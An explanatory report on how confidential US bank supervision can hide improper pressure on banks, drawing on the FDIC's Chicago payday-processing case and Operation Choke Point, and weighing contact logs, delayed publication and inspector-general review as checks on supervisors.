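# Records, delayed publication and inspector-general review as checks on confidential supervision

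## How bank supervision works in private, and why that can be misused

Bank supervision is the continuing examination of banks by public bodies with access to the banks' internal information. It differs from rule-writing, which happens in public, and from prosecution, which follows a breach of the law. Three federal agencies do most of it in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises about 2,700 banks, mostly state-chartered ones outside the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises 986 national banks, federal savings associations and branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The counts come from the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026),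 a joint rule that revised much of the two agencies' procedure.

Almost all bank supervision is confidential, for reasons that courts have accepted for decades. That confidentiality has also let officials pressure banks over lawful business without having to show legal grounds. Any public body that inspects AI developers and has to keep their secrets will face the same problem.

### What examiners do

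Examiners are a supervisor's field staff. FDIC examiners visit banks to assess their financial condition, management and compliance with the law, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's audit *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). They run separate examinations of matters such as consumer protection and information technology. At larger banks, OCC staff examine one subject after another throughout the year, send a letter after each examination, and combine the results in an annual report of examination.

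The bank also receives a rating, which depositors and customers never see. US supervisors use the CAMELS scale, named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. Any score worse than 2 counts as less than satisfactory, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

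### From a remark to an order

Examiners usually first raise a concern by telling a bank's managers, in a meeting or by phone, that a practice looks unwise. The FDIC used to call this moral suasion. Under two of its manuals, moral suasion or a written recommendation was enough for many problems, although no FDIC policy defined "moral suasion."

Since August 2026 the agencies have tried to separate advice from demands more clearly. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners, allows them to make a "supervisory observation" about a weakness too slight for a formal finding. The examiner must put it in writing, state that the bank need not act on it, and enter it in the OCC's records. Examiners may not ask for a plan in response or track whether the bank changes anything, but they may still use the underlying facts to support a rating.

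A more serious concern becomes a written finding, which supervisors call a matter requiring attention, or MRA. An examiner may issue one for a substantive violation of banking law, or for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC and FDIC illustrate the test with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They say examiners could have foreseen a considerable rise in interest rates during 2022, so a bank's exposure to such a rise could have justified an MRA. Each MRA goes to the bank's board and sets out one concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the correction the OCC expects, and management's commitment to make it, with dates and the people responsible.

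If the bank does not fix the problem in time, the supervisor can take informal enforcement action. This is usually a memorandum of understanding with the bank, though the OCC can also set a higher minimum capital ratio for that one bank. "Informal" chiefly means that the supervisor does not normally publish these documents and that breaking a memorandum is not in itself a legal ground for an order. The documents still carry deadlines, and the OCC's enforcement lawyers help draft them.

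The last step is a formal order, most importantly the cease-and-desist order, which is called a consent order when the bank's board agrees to it. Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), another staff manual, the agency generally publishes such orders, can enforce them in federal court and can fine a bank that violates one. A wilful violation is grounds for receivership, in which the government takes over the bank. The OCC normally takes these steps in order but reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time.

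An order needs a legal basis, such as a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". Congress never defined that phrase, and some courts relied on a 1966 formula about practices that carry "abnormal risk". The 2026 rule has been in force since 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It is the first regulation to define the phrase: an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or cause the insurance fund a loss if it continues. The word "likely" makes this test stricter than the one for an MRA, which uses "could reasonably be expected". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

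### Why most banks comply before the last step

Ratings give banks a strong reason to follow examiners' advice, whatever its legal status. A bank whose rating falls to 3 may have its acquisitions blocked, lose access to fast-track review of its applications and pay more for deposit insurance, and its parent company can lose full power to enter new financial businesses. Supervisory data for 2000 to 2025 suggest that the management component has influenced the overall score more than any other. In scoring management, examiners have considered how responsive a bank is to supervisors' recommendations, though regulators proposed in May 2026 to drop this factor. A bank that declines an examiner's advice may therefore receive a lower rating.

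Holding out is also expensive. Banks that hire outside consultants to clear an MRA can pay up to $1,200 an hour, and the OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year from receiving fewer findings. Settling in a memorandum also keeps the matter from a bank's depositors and competitors, because normally only the last step, an order from the supervisor, is public.

All this gives the early steps more force than their legal status suggests. The OCC and FDIC hold that a bank must act on an MRA, but accept that failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that favours lighter regulation, describes such findings as informal communications that often operate as "de facto mandates". The FDIC acknowledges that negative feedback during examinations may discourage banks from some activities and so reduce the services they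 offer, though it has no data to measure the effect.

### The law behind the secrecy

Supervisors call the records of this process confidential supervisory information, or CSI. Examples include examination reports, supervisory correspondence, investigation files and internal memoranda, according to the OCC's proposal to revise its disclosure rules (OCC, 2026). Under the existing rules, a bank may share such material with its own directors, staff, lawyers and auditors when business requires it, but it needs the OCC's prior approval for most other purposes. The rules also mention criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. The OCC and the FDIC both proposed relaxing these limits in 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026).

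Agencies can refuse public requests for these records under Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that generally gives anyone a right to federal records. The exemption covers matters "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports on financial institutions. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act collects the court decisions, which interpret the exemption very broadly. In 1980 a federal appeals court read it as giving "absolute protection" regardless of how the agency obtained a report. Judges have applied it to banks that no longer exist, to emails and notes, and to institutions that are not banks, such as brokers and debt collectors. ACUS's *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995), a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described the protection as unusual and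 noted that the exemption permits agencies to withhold records but does not require them to.

Congress has made one clear exception. Under a 1991 law, when a bank's failure causes a material loss to the insurance fund, the responsible agency's inspector general must write a report. The agency must release the report on request and cannot use Exemption 8 to withhold anything except customers' identities.

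In lawsuits, a separate doctrine called the bank examination privilege lets a supervisor keep its opinions and recommendations, but not purely factual material, out of the evidence that the parties exchange. Exemption 8 generally covers more, because courts in Washington have let agencies withhold facts along with opinions, though some judges elsewhere have refused.

### The case for secrecy

Courts have found that the main purpose of Exemption 8 is to prevent runs. A bank lends out much of what it takes in, so it cannot repay every depositor at once. Suppose an examiner writes that a bank's controls over property lending are poor, and the bank could fix them within six months. If the criticism became public, depositors might withdraw their money for fear that others would withdraw first, and the bank could fail over a fixable problem. Knowing this, examiners might write blander reports.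 The OCC wants more openness than current rules allow, but it accepts that uncontrolled disclosure could cause runs and would inhibit the blunt criticism that banks need.

Examiners have a legal right to see documents, but they also depend on bank staff to mention problems that nobody has asked about. Courts have reasoned that banks would cooperate less if the details reached the public and their competitors. Another argument for confidentiality is that a supervisor that could speak only in public would have to either say nothing about a small problem or make an accusation.

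A dispute over HSBC tested most of these arguments. In 2012 the bank accepted responsibility for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to let an independent monitor inspect it. In January 2015 the monitor delivered a report of more than a thousand pages. He had seen client information in several countries on a promise of confidentiality, relied on candid help from employees at every level, and described weaknesses that criminals could exploit. HSBC said the report also contained its strategies and proprietary methods. The judge overseeing the criminal case thought redactions could deal with the risks. He would have removed employees' names, kept five of the six country reviews sealed and released much of the rest, but an appeals court reversed him on another ground.

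The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed then sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. They had a stronger position than earlier requesters because, since 2016, agencies have generally had to show that they foresee harm from releasing records, even those covered by Exemption 8. But in January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) that the Justice Department had shown such harm for every portion of the report and could withhold all of it. Some of the report's substance was already public, because in April 2015 the department had filed a summary in open court describing how senior managers pushed back against adverse audit findings and how fragmented the bank's compliance technology remained.

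These arguments are strong for recent findings about a bank's capital, liquidity or defences against crime. They seem much weaker for a letter asking a bank to stop serving a lawful type of customer, since the letter may reveal nothing about whether the bank is sound. The text of Exemption 8 does not distinguish between the two.

### How the privacy can be misused

An examiner might telephone a bank about a customer in a legal but unpopular trade. The examiner's agency rates the bank, rules on many of its applications and will examine it again next year. Dropping the customer would do the bank little harm compared with what a quarrel with its supervisor could do. The bank may also be unable to explain its decision. The OCC forbids banks to disclose the existence of any non-public informal action or any proposed order, with narrow exceptions, and supervisory correspondence is CSI whatever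 its subject. The customer learns that the account is closing but not that a public official had a part in it, and so has no decision to appeal and no obvious person to complain to.

The OCC itself now says that its disclosure rules hinder accountability by withholding information the public needs to understand how the agency supervises banks. It also says the rules have made banks reluctant even to ask for permission to disclose.

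When a firm gives way in private, no judge tests the supervisor's reasons either. In 1981, in a case the OCC and FDIC cite in their rule, a federal appeals court refused to let a regulator of savings institutions intervene on the theory that the public might lose confidence in the fairness of a firm's contracts. The court warned that accepting that theory would lead to "open-ended supervision". The case reached court because the regulator had taken formal action. If an official had instead telephoned the firm and it had given way, no court would have heard the argument.

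In Operation Choke Point, which ran mainly in 2013, the Justice Department pursued banks and payment processors that it suspected of helping fraudulent merchants. It issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks supervised by the FDIC. Members of Congress accused the FDIC of pushing banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers, both of which were on a list of merchants associated with high-risk activity that the agency had published in 2011. In *The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s Role in Operation Choke Point*, the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg (2015), blamed a "misperception" and said the agency had withdrawn the list. The FDIC's inspector general later found that, at the banks it sampled, there had been pressure over payday lenders but not over the other listed merchants.

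In the other episode, the FDIC sent banks letters in 2022 and 2023 asking them to halt crypto-related activity or not to expand it. The letters, now called pause letters, became public only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Secrecy can hide leniency toward banks as well as pressure on them. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* reported that the OCC was reviewing confidential warnings it had already sent to banks, to align them with the Trump administration's focus on "material financial risks". Supporters of the new approach think it corrects overreach. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Outsiders cannot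 easily judge who is right about any particular bank, since the warnings are confidential supervisory information (CSI).

### Five questions for any check

Five questions help in judging any check on supervision of this kind.

- What does it capture? A rule that covers only letters and formal findings will miss the telephone call, and an official who wants to avoid scrutiny can choose to telephone.
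- Who sees it? An agency's own head, an inspector general, a legislative committee, the customer who lost an account and the general public have different powers and different reasons to care.
- When do they see it? The danger of a run fades as information ages, but so does the chance of helping the customer.
- Who can act on it? Someone who learns of improper pressure may be able to reverse a decision or discipline an official, or may only be able to write about it.
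- What does it cost? Staff time is the easy part to count. The harder part is the candour that a supervisor loses if banks start to say less, or if examiners stop writing things down.

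## Written records of supervisory contact

Every other check on supervision depends on written records. An inspector general, a court or a legislature can review a telephone call only through notes, emails or the memories of the people who took part. Supervisors can create a record by requiring officials to put certain demands in writing. They can also keep a contact log, a list of each time staff tried to change a firm's conduct, by whatever channel. The FDIC adopted a writing requirement in January 2015, about a year and a half after its Chicago office persuaded a bank not to process payments for a customer the bank could legally serve.

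### The Chicago payday-processing case

The FDIC Office of Inspector General reconstructed the case from emails, letters and interviews. In October 2012 an examiner in Chicago was reviewing data on automated clearing house (ACH) payments, which move money electronically between US bank accounts. One bank had an unusually large volume of returned payments for its state. The bank processed payments for a payday lender, a firm that makes small, costly, short-term loans, and nearly all the returned payments came from that lender. The bank offered an explanation, and the examiners decided to visit.

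On 13 November, a month before the visit, the Chicago Regional Director emailed senior officials in Washington to withdraw his office's recommendation of a candidate for an FDIC advisory committee of community bankers. He cited the bank's tie to the payday lender, although no examiner had yet inspected the bank's controls.

FDIC and state examiners visited on 17 and 18 December and found that the bank had reasonable controls against fraud and against undue credit and operational risk. They wanted a stronger contract with the lender, a plan to reduce returned payments, and a formal process for reporting compliance matters to the board. Although these findings did not amount to a case for ending the relationship, the regional office decided to end it. On 16 January 2013 the Regional Director explained the strategy to the head of the FDIC's consumer protection division in Washington.

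On 8 February an FDIC field supervisor and state examiners held a conference call with the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer. The field supervisor told them that the bank's relationship with the payday lender carried risks that might not be acceptable, and that the FDIC's main concern was the bank's reputation. The evidence was the lender's "F" grade from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that rates how firms treat customers. A letter urging the board to end the relationship would follow. Right after the call the field supervisor emailed a colleague that the grade was the most compelling information the FDIC had, because the bank was legally entitled to keep the customer and was managing the relationship reasonably.

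The letter went out a week later. The regional office told the board that payday loans were costly and of limited use to consumers, that the relationship exposed the bank to several kinds of risk, and that the FDIC generally found activities related to payday lending "unacceptable for an insured depository institution." No FDIC policy supported that last statement. The agency's written guidance allowed banks with adequate controls to serve payday lenders. Neither the field supervisor nor the Regional Director had asked the FDIC's lawyers whether the agency had grounds for persuading the bank to end the relationship.

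The bank resisted for four months. The state regulator did not mention the payday lender in its own May examination report, and its staff later told the auditors that they had no objection to the relationship. On 18 June the chief executive wrote that the bank would stop processing the payments, but pointed out that nobody had cited it for breaking any law and that its consultant had found no significant financial, reputational or legal risk. The chief executive also expressed disappointment that the FDIC could force a bank to end a business relationship over reputation alone. The next day the field supervisor told a colleague that the office was succeeding through "moral persuasion" and that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any."

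No one outside Chicago had the whole file. The bank's directors had the FDIC's letter but not the emails conceding the legal point. The division head in Washington had monthly status reports, which mentioned that the bank was expected to leave the business, but he did not receive the letter or the bank's reply until early July. A log entry for the 8 February call would have recorded the examiners' favourable findings together with the request to drop the customer and the weak grounds for it, while the bank was still deciding what to do. Instead, the auditors assembled those facts in 2015.

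An entry would probably not have stopped the pressure by itself, because a record is a weak check when it goes only to people who share the writer's view of payday lending. The division head knew about the strategy from January and did not object. Nobody told the Regional Director that his letter contradicted FDIC policy until Operation Choke Point had reached the press. That autumn both men contacted the bank to clarify the agency's position, but the bank still ended the payment processing, while continuing to provide the lender with other services.

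### The policy of 28 January 2015

The FDIC's remedy governed what staff must do before they recommend or require that a bank close a customer's deposit account. When the FDIC (2015) announced it, the agency also opened a confidential line to its ombudsman for banks that thought examiners were ignoring its policies. The internal procedure had five parts:

1. Examiners may not informally suggest closing an account. They may not informally criticise how a bank manages the risks of its deposit accounts either; such criticism has to go into the written report of examination.
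2. An examiner who wants an account closed must write down the supervisory basis, including any law or regulation that he or she believes somebody is violating. Risk to the bank's reputation cannot be the only reason.
3. Regional office staff and lawyers must vet the finding before it enters a report or the agency takes supervisory action.
4. The Regional Director must approve the recommendation in writing before anybody gives it to the bank's management or discusses it with them.
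5. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, the Regional Directors must report all such requests, with the basis for each, to the FDIC's board and to the heads of its two supervisory divisions.

Parts 2 and 3 directly address the Chicago case, where the field supervisor argued mainly from reputation and no lawyer had reviewed his argument. The sequence in part 4 also matters. In Chicago the telephone call came a week before the letter, so the bank's managers already knew what the FDIC wanted when the official text arrived. Written approval from the Regional Director would have added little there, because the strategy was his.

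### What the empty reports mean

The first two quarterly reports, covering the first half of 2015, listed no requests to close an account. In May 2019 the *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, which set out the policy for the public as part of a settlement with payday lenders, confirmed that Regional Directors had reported no such recommendation since January 2015, a period of 17 full quarters.

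The most favorable explanation is that the policy deterred examiners. The FDIC's chairman presented it to supervisory staff on a national conference call and met with all six Regional Directors to stress compliance. But three of those directors told the auditors that the tone from Washington had already changed in the autumn of 2013, when Congress began asking questions. If the pressure did stop, Congress's questions may have done as much to stop it as the policy did.

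There were also few cases to begin with. The auditors read four years of monthly status reports, up to the end of 2014, and found concerns about processing payments for payday lenders at only three banks. At that rate, two quarters in a row would pass without a case by chance about two times in three. Seventeen empty quarters are harder to attribute to chance, since the same rough arithmetic puts the odds at about one in 25. Something had changed by 2019, either in what officials did or in what they reported.

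Pressure may have moved to conversations that nobody reported. Kenneth Wainstein, a Davis Polk lawyer whom the FDIC had hired to review the affair, noted that in the earlier period the agency kept few written records of informal oral communications, where moral suasion would probably have happened (Wainstein, 2020, *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants*). Status reports also left out some written communications. The auditors found three banks in them, all in the Chicago region, so the reports had omitted a 2014 email in which an Atlanta supervisor discouraged another bank from similar business. A quarterly return from the same Regional Directors could have similar gaps.

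The best-supported explanation is that the rule was too narrow. It covered deposit accounts, and the FDIC Office of Inspector General noticed at once that it did not explicitly address other products, such as credit. Almost none of the pressure described in the audit concerned deposit accounts. In 2006 the FDIC pressured 11 banks into ending their payday lending. In 2012 its regional offices talked two banks out of offering a short-term advance on customers' deposits. Between 2009 and 2012 it forced three banks to stop lending against expected tax refunds. In the Chicago case, which best illustrates the need for the policy, the disputed service was payment processing and the bank kept providing the lender with other services, so the policy, read literally, might not have required a report.

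### The conversations the FDIC decided not to track

The FDIC's board dealt with part of this gap on 29 July 2016, five months after an inspector general's report on the tax-refund loans that ABA Banking Journal's *Under Criticism, FDIC Amends Exam Appeals Process* (2016) called "blistering". The same day, the board proposed letting banks appeal against an FDIC decision to start informal enforcement action.

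The FDIC (2016) extended the writing requirement to every supervisory recommendation, which it defined as a communication meant to inform a bank of changes the FDIC thinks the bank needs to make. Staff may explain a recommendation orally but must also put it in writing. They must describe the deficiency and the harm it could cause, specify the correction, and accurately record management's response. The definition applies to any product, so it would cover a demand to stop lending against tax refunds.

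The board also wanted to protect and encourage ordinary conversation, in which bankers often ask examiners what works well at other banks and examiners make small suggestions. It ruled that staff should not use informal communication to convey expectations, and that such communication "will not be tracked" in later examinations. This protects banks, since an examiner should not return a year later and ask why a bank ignored a passing remark. It also means that the FDIC keeps no list of these remarks. If an examiner does convey an expectation by telephone, the statement makes that improper but creates no evidence that it happened.

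The FDIC had to keep reminding supervisory staff of the limits. It sent further memos in 2016 and 2017, ran focus groups in 2018 to check whether examiners understood the limits, and started new training in 2019. The training used Operation Choke Point as a case study, and lawyers for the payday lenders who had sued the FDIC reviewed the materials. Wainstein thought these measures were reasonably designed to prevent a recurrence. Two years after his review, the FDIC began sending the pause letters, which put the pressure in writing. A writing requirement can produce evidence of officials' demands without ensuring that the demands are proper.

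The 2019 settlement gave businesses that lose their accounts a limited way to learn of FDIC pressure on their bank. A business may now complain to the FDIC. If the agency investigates and concludes that its staff pressured the bank in breach of policy, it will tell the bank, which may then tell the business. However, a business must already suspect the FDIC's involvement to make such a complaint.

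### The 2026 ban on pressure over reputation

The OCC and FDIC stopped examining banks for reputation risk in early 2025 and made the change binding with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), neither agency may criticise a bank for reputation risk, formally or informally, or encourage it to drop a customer on that ground. They also may not press a bank to drop a customer over political or religious views, or solely over a lawful but politically disfavoured business that they think threatens the bank's reputation. The ban covers oral feedback, including telephone calls, and any other communication by any employee, even one that the agency calls informal, preliminary or unapproved.

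The agencies' explanation of the rule mentions no duty to record such contacts. One member of the public wanted banks to report every deposit account they closed and the agencies to publish the data annually. Others wanted customers to receive written reasons. The agencies replied that the rule governed only their own conduct, so requirements on banks were outside its scope. They also said that suggestions about how supervisors communicate were outside its scope, although such communication is the agencies' own conduct.

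The omission makes the ban hard to enforce. To judge whether an official meant to punish a lawful business, the agencies will look for weak justifications and for different treatment of similar banks. Both tests need a record of what officials asked for and why. The FDIC admitted in the same document that it lacks the information to count how many times it took the kind of action the rule forbids, although it had been collecting quarterly reports on account closures for 11 years.

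The OCC could count some of its cases because its examiners record the type of risk behind each matter requiring attention. Examiners listed reputation as a primary or secondary concern in about 17% of these findings over roughly a decade. The share rose from under 3% in 2016 to about 25% in 2017. It was still 15% in 2024, then fell to 2% in 2025 and zero in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, software that rates how subjective a text is gave an average score of 0.43 to findings that mentioned reputation and 0.33 to those that did not. The measure is crude, but it could be calculated because the findings were in writing, unlike telephone calls.

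Other federal measures have not filled the gap. The Federal Reserve proposed its own general prohibition on the use of reputation risk in February 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk*. In June all three agencies deleted references to reputation risk from their joint documents and said the changes were limited to that, according to Ballard Spahr's *Banking Agencies Update Interagency Documents To Remove Reputational Risk References* (2026). The OCC's record of supervisory observations comes closest to a log, but an official who improperly telephones a bank about a customer is unlikely to record the call there.

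### Contact records outside bank supervision

US tax law has a stronger version of the FDIC's quarterly report. Under section 6103(g) of the Internal Revenue Code, which dates from the reforms after Watergate, a president who wants to see a citizen's tax return must personally sign a written request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the president must report the names, returns and reasons to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The committee keeps the reports confidential unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The main exception to the reporting requirement is for people who were working for the executive branch when the president asked.

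This arrangement protects the taxpayer's privacy while still showing the record to people who do not work for the president, whereas the FDIC's reports went to its own board. A companion provision enacted in 1998, section 7217, covers requests that a president is unlikely to put in writing. It bars the White House and most cabinet members from asking the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Any employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, so the person under pressure must also make a record.

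The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications and broadcasting, applies "permit-but-disclose" rules to many of its proceedings. Companies and lobbyists may meet officials privately about a pending decision, but they must then file a memorandum in the public docket, normally within two business days, listing who attended and summarising the arguments and data they presented. This works because the outsiders are trying to influence the FCC. In bank supervision, the agency is trying to influence the bank, and a public memorandum from the bank would disclose supervisory information and might annoy its examiner. A confidential account from the bank would still be useful, because the agency's version would no longer be the only one.

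The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings captured tone and hesitation, most of which minutes would have lost. In one case, supervisors who had doubts about a Goldman deal raised them very gently with the firm. But a supervisor that recorded everything would have trouble getting anyone to speak freely, and these tapes became public only because Segarra broke the rules and then fell out with her employer.

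Congress has considered requiring banking agencies to justify some requests in writing. The House of Representatives passed the Financial Institution Customer Protection Act in 2016 and again in 2017, but the Senate passed neither version. The bill would have required an agency that asked a bank to close an account, even informally, to put the request in writing and give its reasons. In most cases the customer would have learned the reasons too, and each agency would have reported to Congress every year how many requests it had made. Senators have proposed similar disclosure for officials' communications with online platforms about restricting users' speech.

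### What a usable log contains

A written record should be required whenever an official asks, advises or encourages a firm to stop, limit or avoid a lawful activity, customer or product. This rule would probably produce a modest number of records, whereas a log of every conversation would be expensive and mostly dull. The cases above suggest what each record should contain.

- The date, the channel, and the names and posts of everybody on both sides.
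- The activity, customer or product, with no restriction to particular categories.
- What the official asked for, including mild requests. In 2006 the FDIC told eight banks to leave payday lending or explain how they would fix its problems, and told three others only to consider leaving. All 11 had stopped by August.
- The reason and the legal basis, with "none" as a permitted answer, and whether a lawyer has reviewed them.
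- What examiners have already found, including findings in the firm's favour.
- Who told the official to make the request. The Chicago Regional Director remembered a senior official instructing him and his peers, in late 2010 or early 2011, to demand exit plans from banks that facilitated payday lending. That official denied it. Wainstein criticised the audit for leaving the contradiction unresolved.
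- The firm's response, and what eventually happened to the customer or product.

Staff should make log entries within a few days and correct them only by adding a dated note, so that nobody can rewrite the reasons later. The firm should receive a copy and have the right to add its own version. The log also has to be searchable in one place. At the time of the audit, the FDIC did not centrally track its letters to banks about ACH processing. Its inspector general also could not search the agency's informal agreements with banks, some of which may have directed a bank to drop a customer.

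The log needs a regular reader outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a committee bound by confidentiality. The Chicago strategy appeared in monthly reports to Washington for seven months, and the officials who received them let it continue.

### Objections to logging

Examiners and bankers may say less if they know that someone is recording their contacts. The FDIC's board plainly worried about this in 2016. So did a commenter on the 2026 rule, who asked the agencies to confirm that examiners could still talk with banks about strategy and customer relationships. The agencies confirmed it. A rule that requires records of only a few kinds of contact leaves most of those conversations unaffected. It does make it harder to give a useful warning, such as a hint that a particular customer looks like a fraudster, and a cautious examiner might keep quiet to avoid the form.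 Requiring a record soon after the call is therefore better than requiring approval before it, at least where the examiner suspects a crime. The FDIC's 2015 policy requires approval first.

Logging would also reduce the kind of candour that exposed the Chicago case. The field supervisor conceded in an email to a colleague that the legal position was weak. The division head in Washington told the auditors that he had not corrected another official's hostile emails about payday lenders because he thought nobody else would see them. People write more carefully when they expect an audience. That is a loss for later investigators, though it would be a gain if officials took the same care in what they say to banks.

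Evasion is a more serious problem, since an official who knows that a request is improper can leave it out of the log. The log still helps, because a missing entry is itself a breach and is easier to prove than a political motive. The proof has to come from the bank, which may fear its examiner. ABA Banking Journal reported in 2016 that the American Bankers Association backed bills with safeguards against retaliation. An inspector general can reduce the risk to any one bank by interviewing a sample of banks every year and comparing their answers with the log, which would show fairly quickly whether officials were leaving calls out. In the 2015 audit, executives at 19 banks agreed to interviews, and those at three of them said the FDIC had pressured them to end relationships with payment processors.

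Officials can also record a respectable reason in place of the real one. The letter to the Chicago bank listed third-party, compliance and legal risk alongside reputation, while the writer of the private emails thought the best evidence was a Better Business Bureau grade. The OCC and FDIC expect the same problem under their new rule and warn staff against using money-laundering concerns as a pretext. The fall in the OCC's reputation findings to zero is therefore ambiguous, because examiners may have dropped the concern or may be describing it under another heading. According to the OCC, most findings that named reputation had also named other risks, so the total number of findings might not fall.

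Even a false reason in a log is easier to challenge than no reason, because it commits the agency to a standard that an outside reader can check against its treatment of other banks and against what the examiners found on their visit. In Chicago, a reader could have compared an entry citing serious risk with a December finding that the controls were reasonable.

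## Publishing supervisory records after a set delay

Under a delayed-publication rule, an agency publishes a record by default once a fixed time has passed, so nobody has to sue for it or guess that it exists. This lets the public eventually read records such as contact logs, which are of little use if only an inspector general reads them and then loses interest. The delay gives the bank time to fix its problem and allows time for depositors' worries to ease. The Federal Reserve already publishes its loans to individual banks after two years. In August 2026 the OCC proposed a 25-year delay for its own records.

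### How a lag rule works

The event that starts the delay matters as much as its length. Banks that need cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, and the Federal Reserve discloses each loan about two years after making it, so the delay starts on a date nobody can dispute (Federal Reserve, 2010). For emergency lending programmes, it names the borrowers one year after the programme's authorisation ends, however long the programme has run (Federal Reserve, 2018). Both rules come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010.

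Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, review companies' filings, write to the companies with questions, and publish the letters and replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review closes. Counting the delay from the end of the review keeps the correspondence confidential while it is going on, but if nobody closes the review, the letters are never published. A supervisor could ask a bank to pause some activity and never return to the subject. For informal pressure, counting from the date of the letter or call is therefore safer.

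Releasing records in batches can lengthen the delay. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, releases each year's meeting transcripts together after a five-year lag, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*. The 2020 transcripts came out in January 2026, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026), so readers waited almost six years for the January 2020 meeting's transcript.

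An agency can release records automatically or wait for a request. The Federal Reserve posts discount-window data every quarter, and its *Quarterly Transaction Data* lists the borrower, the loan and repayment dates, the interest rate and the collateral. Release on request is weaker because the requester has to know roughly what to ask for, and a customer who has lost an account seldom does. Automatic release can also make related records public. The Federal Reserve treats one of its reports on borrowing banks as confidential under the Freedom of Information Act only until it has named the borrower in the discount-window data, after a two-year delay.

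Publishing records without names is a compromise that protects small banks better than large ones. Each quarter, the FDIC publishes the combined assets of all banks rated 4 or 5 without naming them. If one of the largest banks joined that group, the total would jump and analysts could work out which bank it was. A record of supervisory pressure may name a bank, a customer and several officials, and an agency could treat each differently. Removing the bank's name but keeping the officials' posts and the text of their request would protect most banks and still let readers judge the officials.

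An agency can also publish different accounts of the same event at different times. The FOMC explains its decision immediately after a meeting, describes its deliberations in detail about three weeks later, and releases transcripts and staff papers after about five years, according to the Federal Reserve. The public learns the main arguments while it can still object, and each member's exact words stay private for years. Notes on the Crises (2024), a newsletter, contrasts the FOMC with the Fed's Board of Governors, which has no release date for transcripts of its closed meetings. The Board, unlike the FOMC, is responsible for bank supervision.

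### The OCC's 25-year proposal

The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin of 3 August, lists the release of "certain aged CSI" (confidential supervisory information) among the main changes in the agency's proposed disclosure rules. The provision would apply to Freedom of Information Act requests for records that the OCC created or received at least 25 years earlier. The OCC would release a requested record unless one of the Act's exemptions covers it and there is also good cause to withhold it. Exemption 8 already covers nearly everything an examiner writes, so the release of most records would depend on the new "good cause" test.

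The OCC would decide for itself whether there is good cause to withhold a record. It says good cause may exist if disclosure would conflict with the purposes of its disclosure rules, or if another law forbids disclosure. For example, it might withhold a 30-year-old record containing personal information, or release it with the personal details removed. That example is reasonable, but the test is loose because one purpose of the rules is to protect confidential information. The agency would also keep the power to attach conditions to any disclosure or to prohibit it case by case. A short list of permitted reasons for withholding would give less discretion to an agency that the record may embarrass.

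The OCC argues that a 25-year delay is safe. Most of the people involved will have left their jobs, so release should not make today's examiners and bankers less frank. Most of the criticisms will no longer apply to the bank, and the information should not help its competitors or frighten its customers. Release would also help the public and academics understand how the OCC supervises banks, and they could comment on its policies and hold it to account.

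The argument about departed staff also counts against such a long delay. If everyone involved has left the agency, it cannot discipline them or ask them to explain their decisions. A customer who lost an account will long since have found another bank or gone out of business. The public could still judge the agency's general approach, which has some value, but historians would benefit more than people with complaints.

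A request made in December 2026 would reach records up to December 2001. Records from 2008, the worst year of the financial crisis, would not open until 2033. The FDIC's letter to the Chicago bank about its payday-lending customer would open in February 2038 if the FDIC adopted the same age. The OCC would be using the same 25-year age that US rules have long set for automatically declassifying national-security documents.

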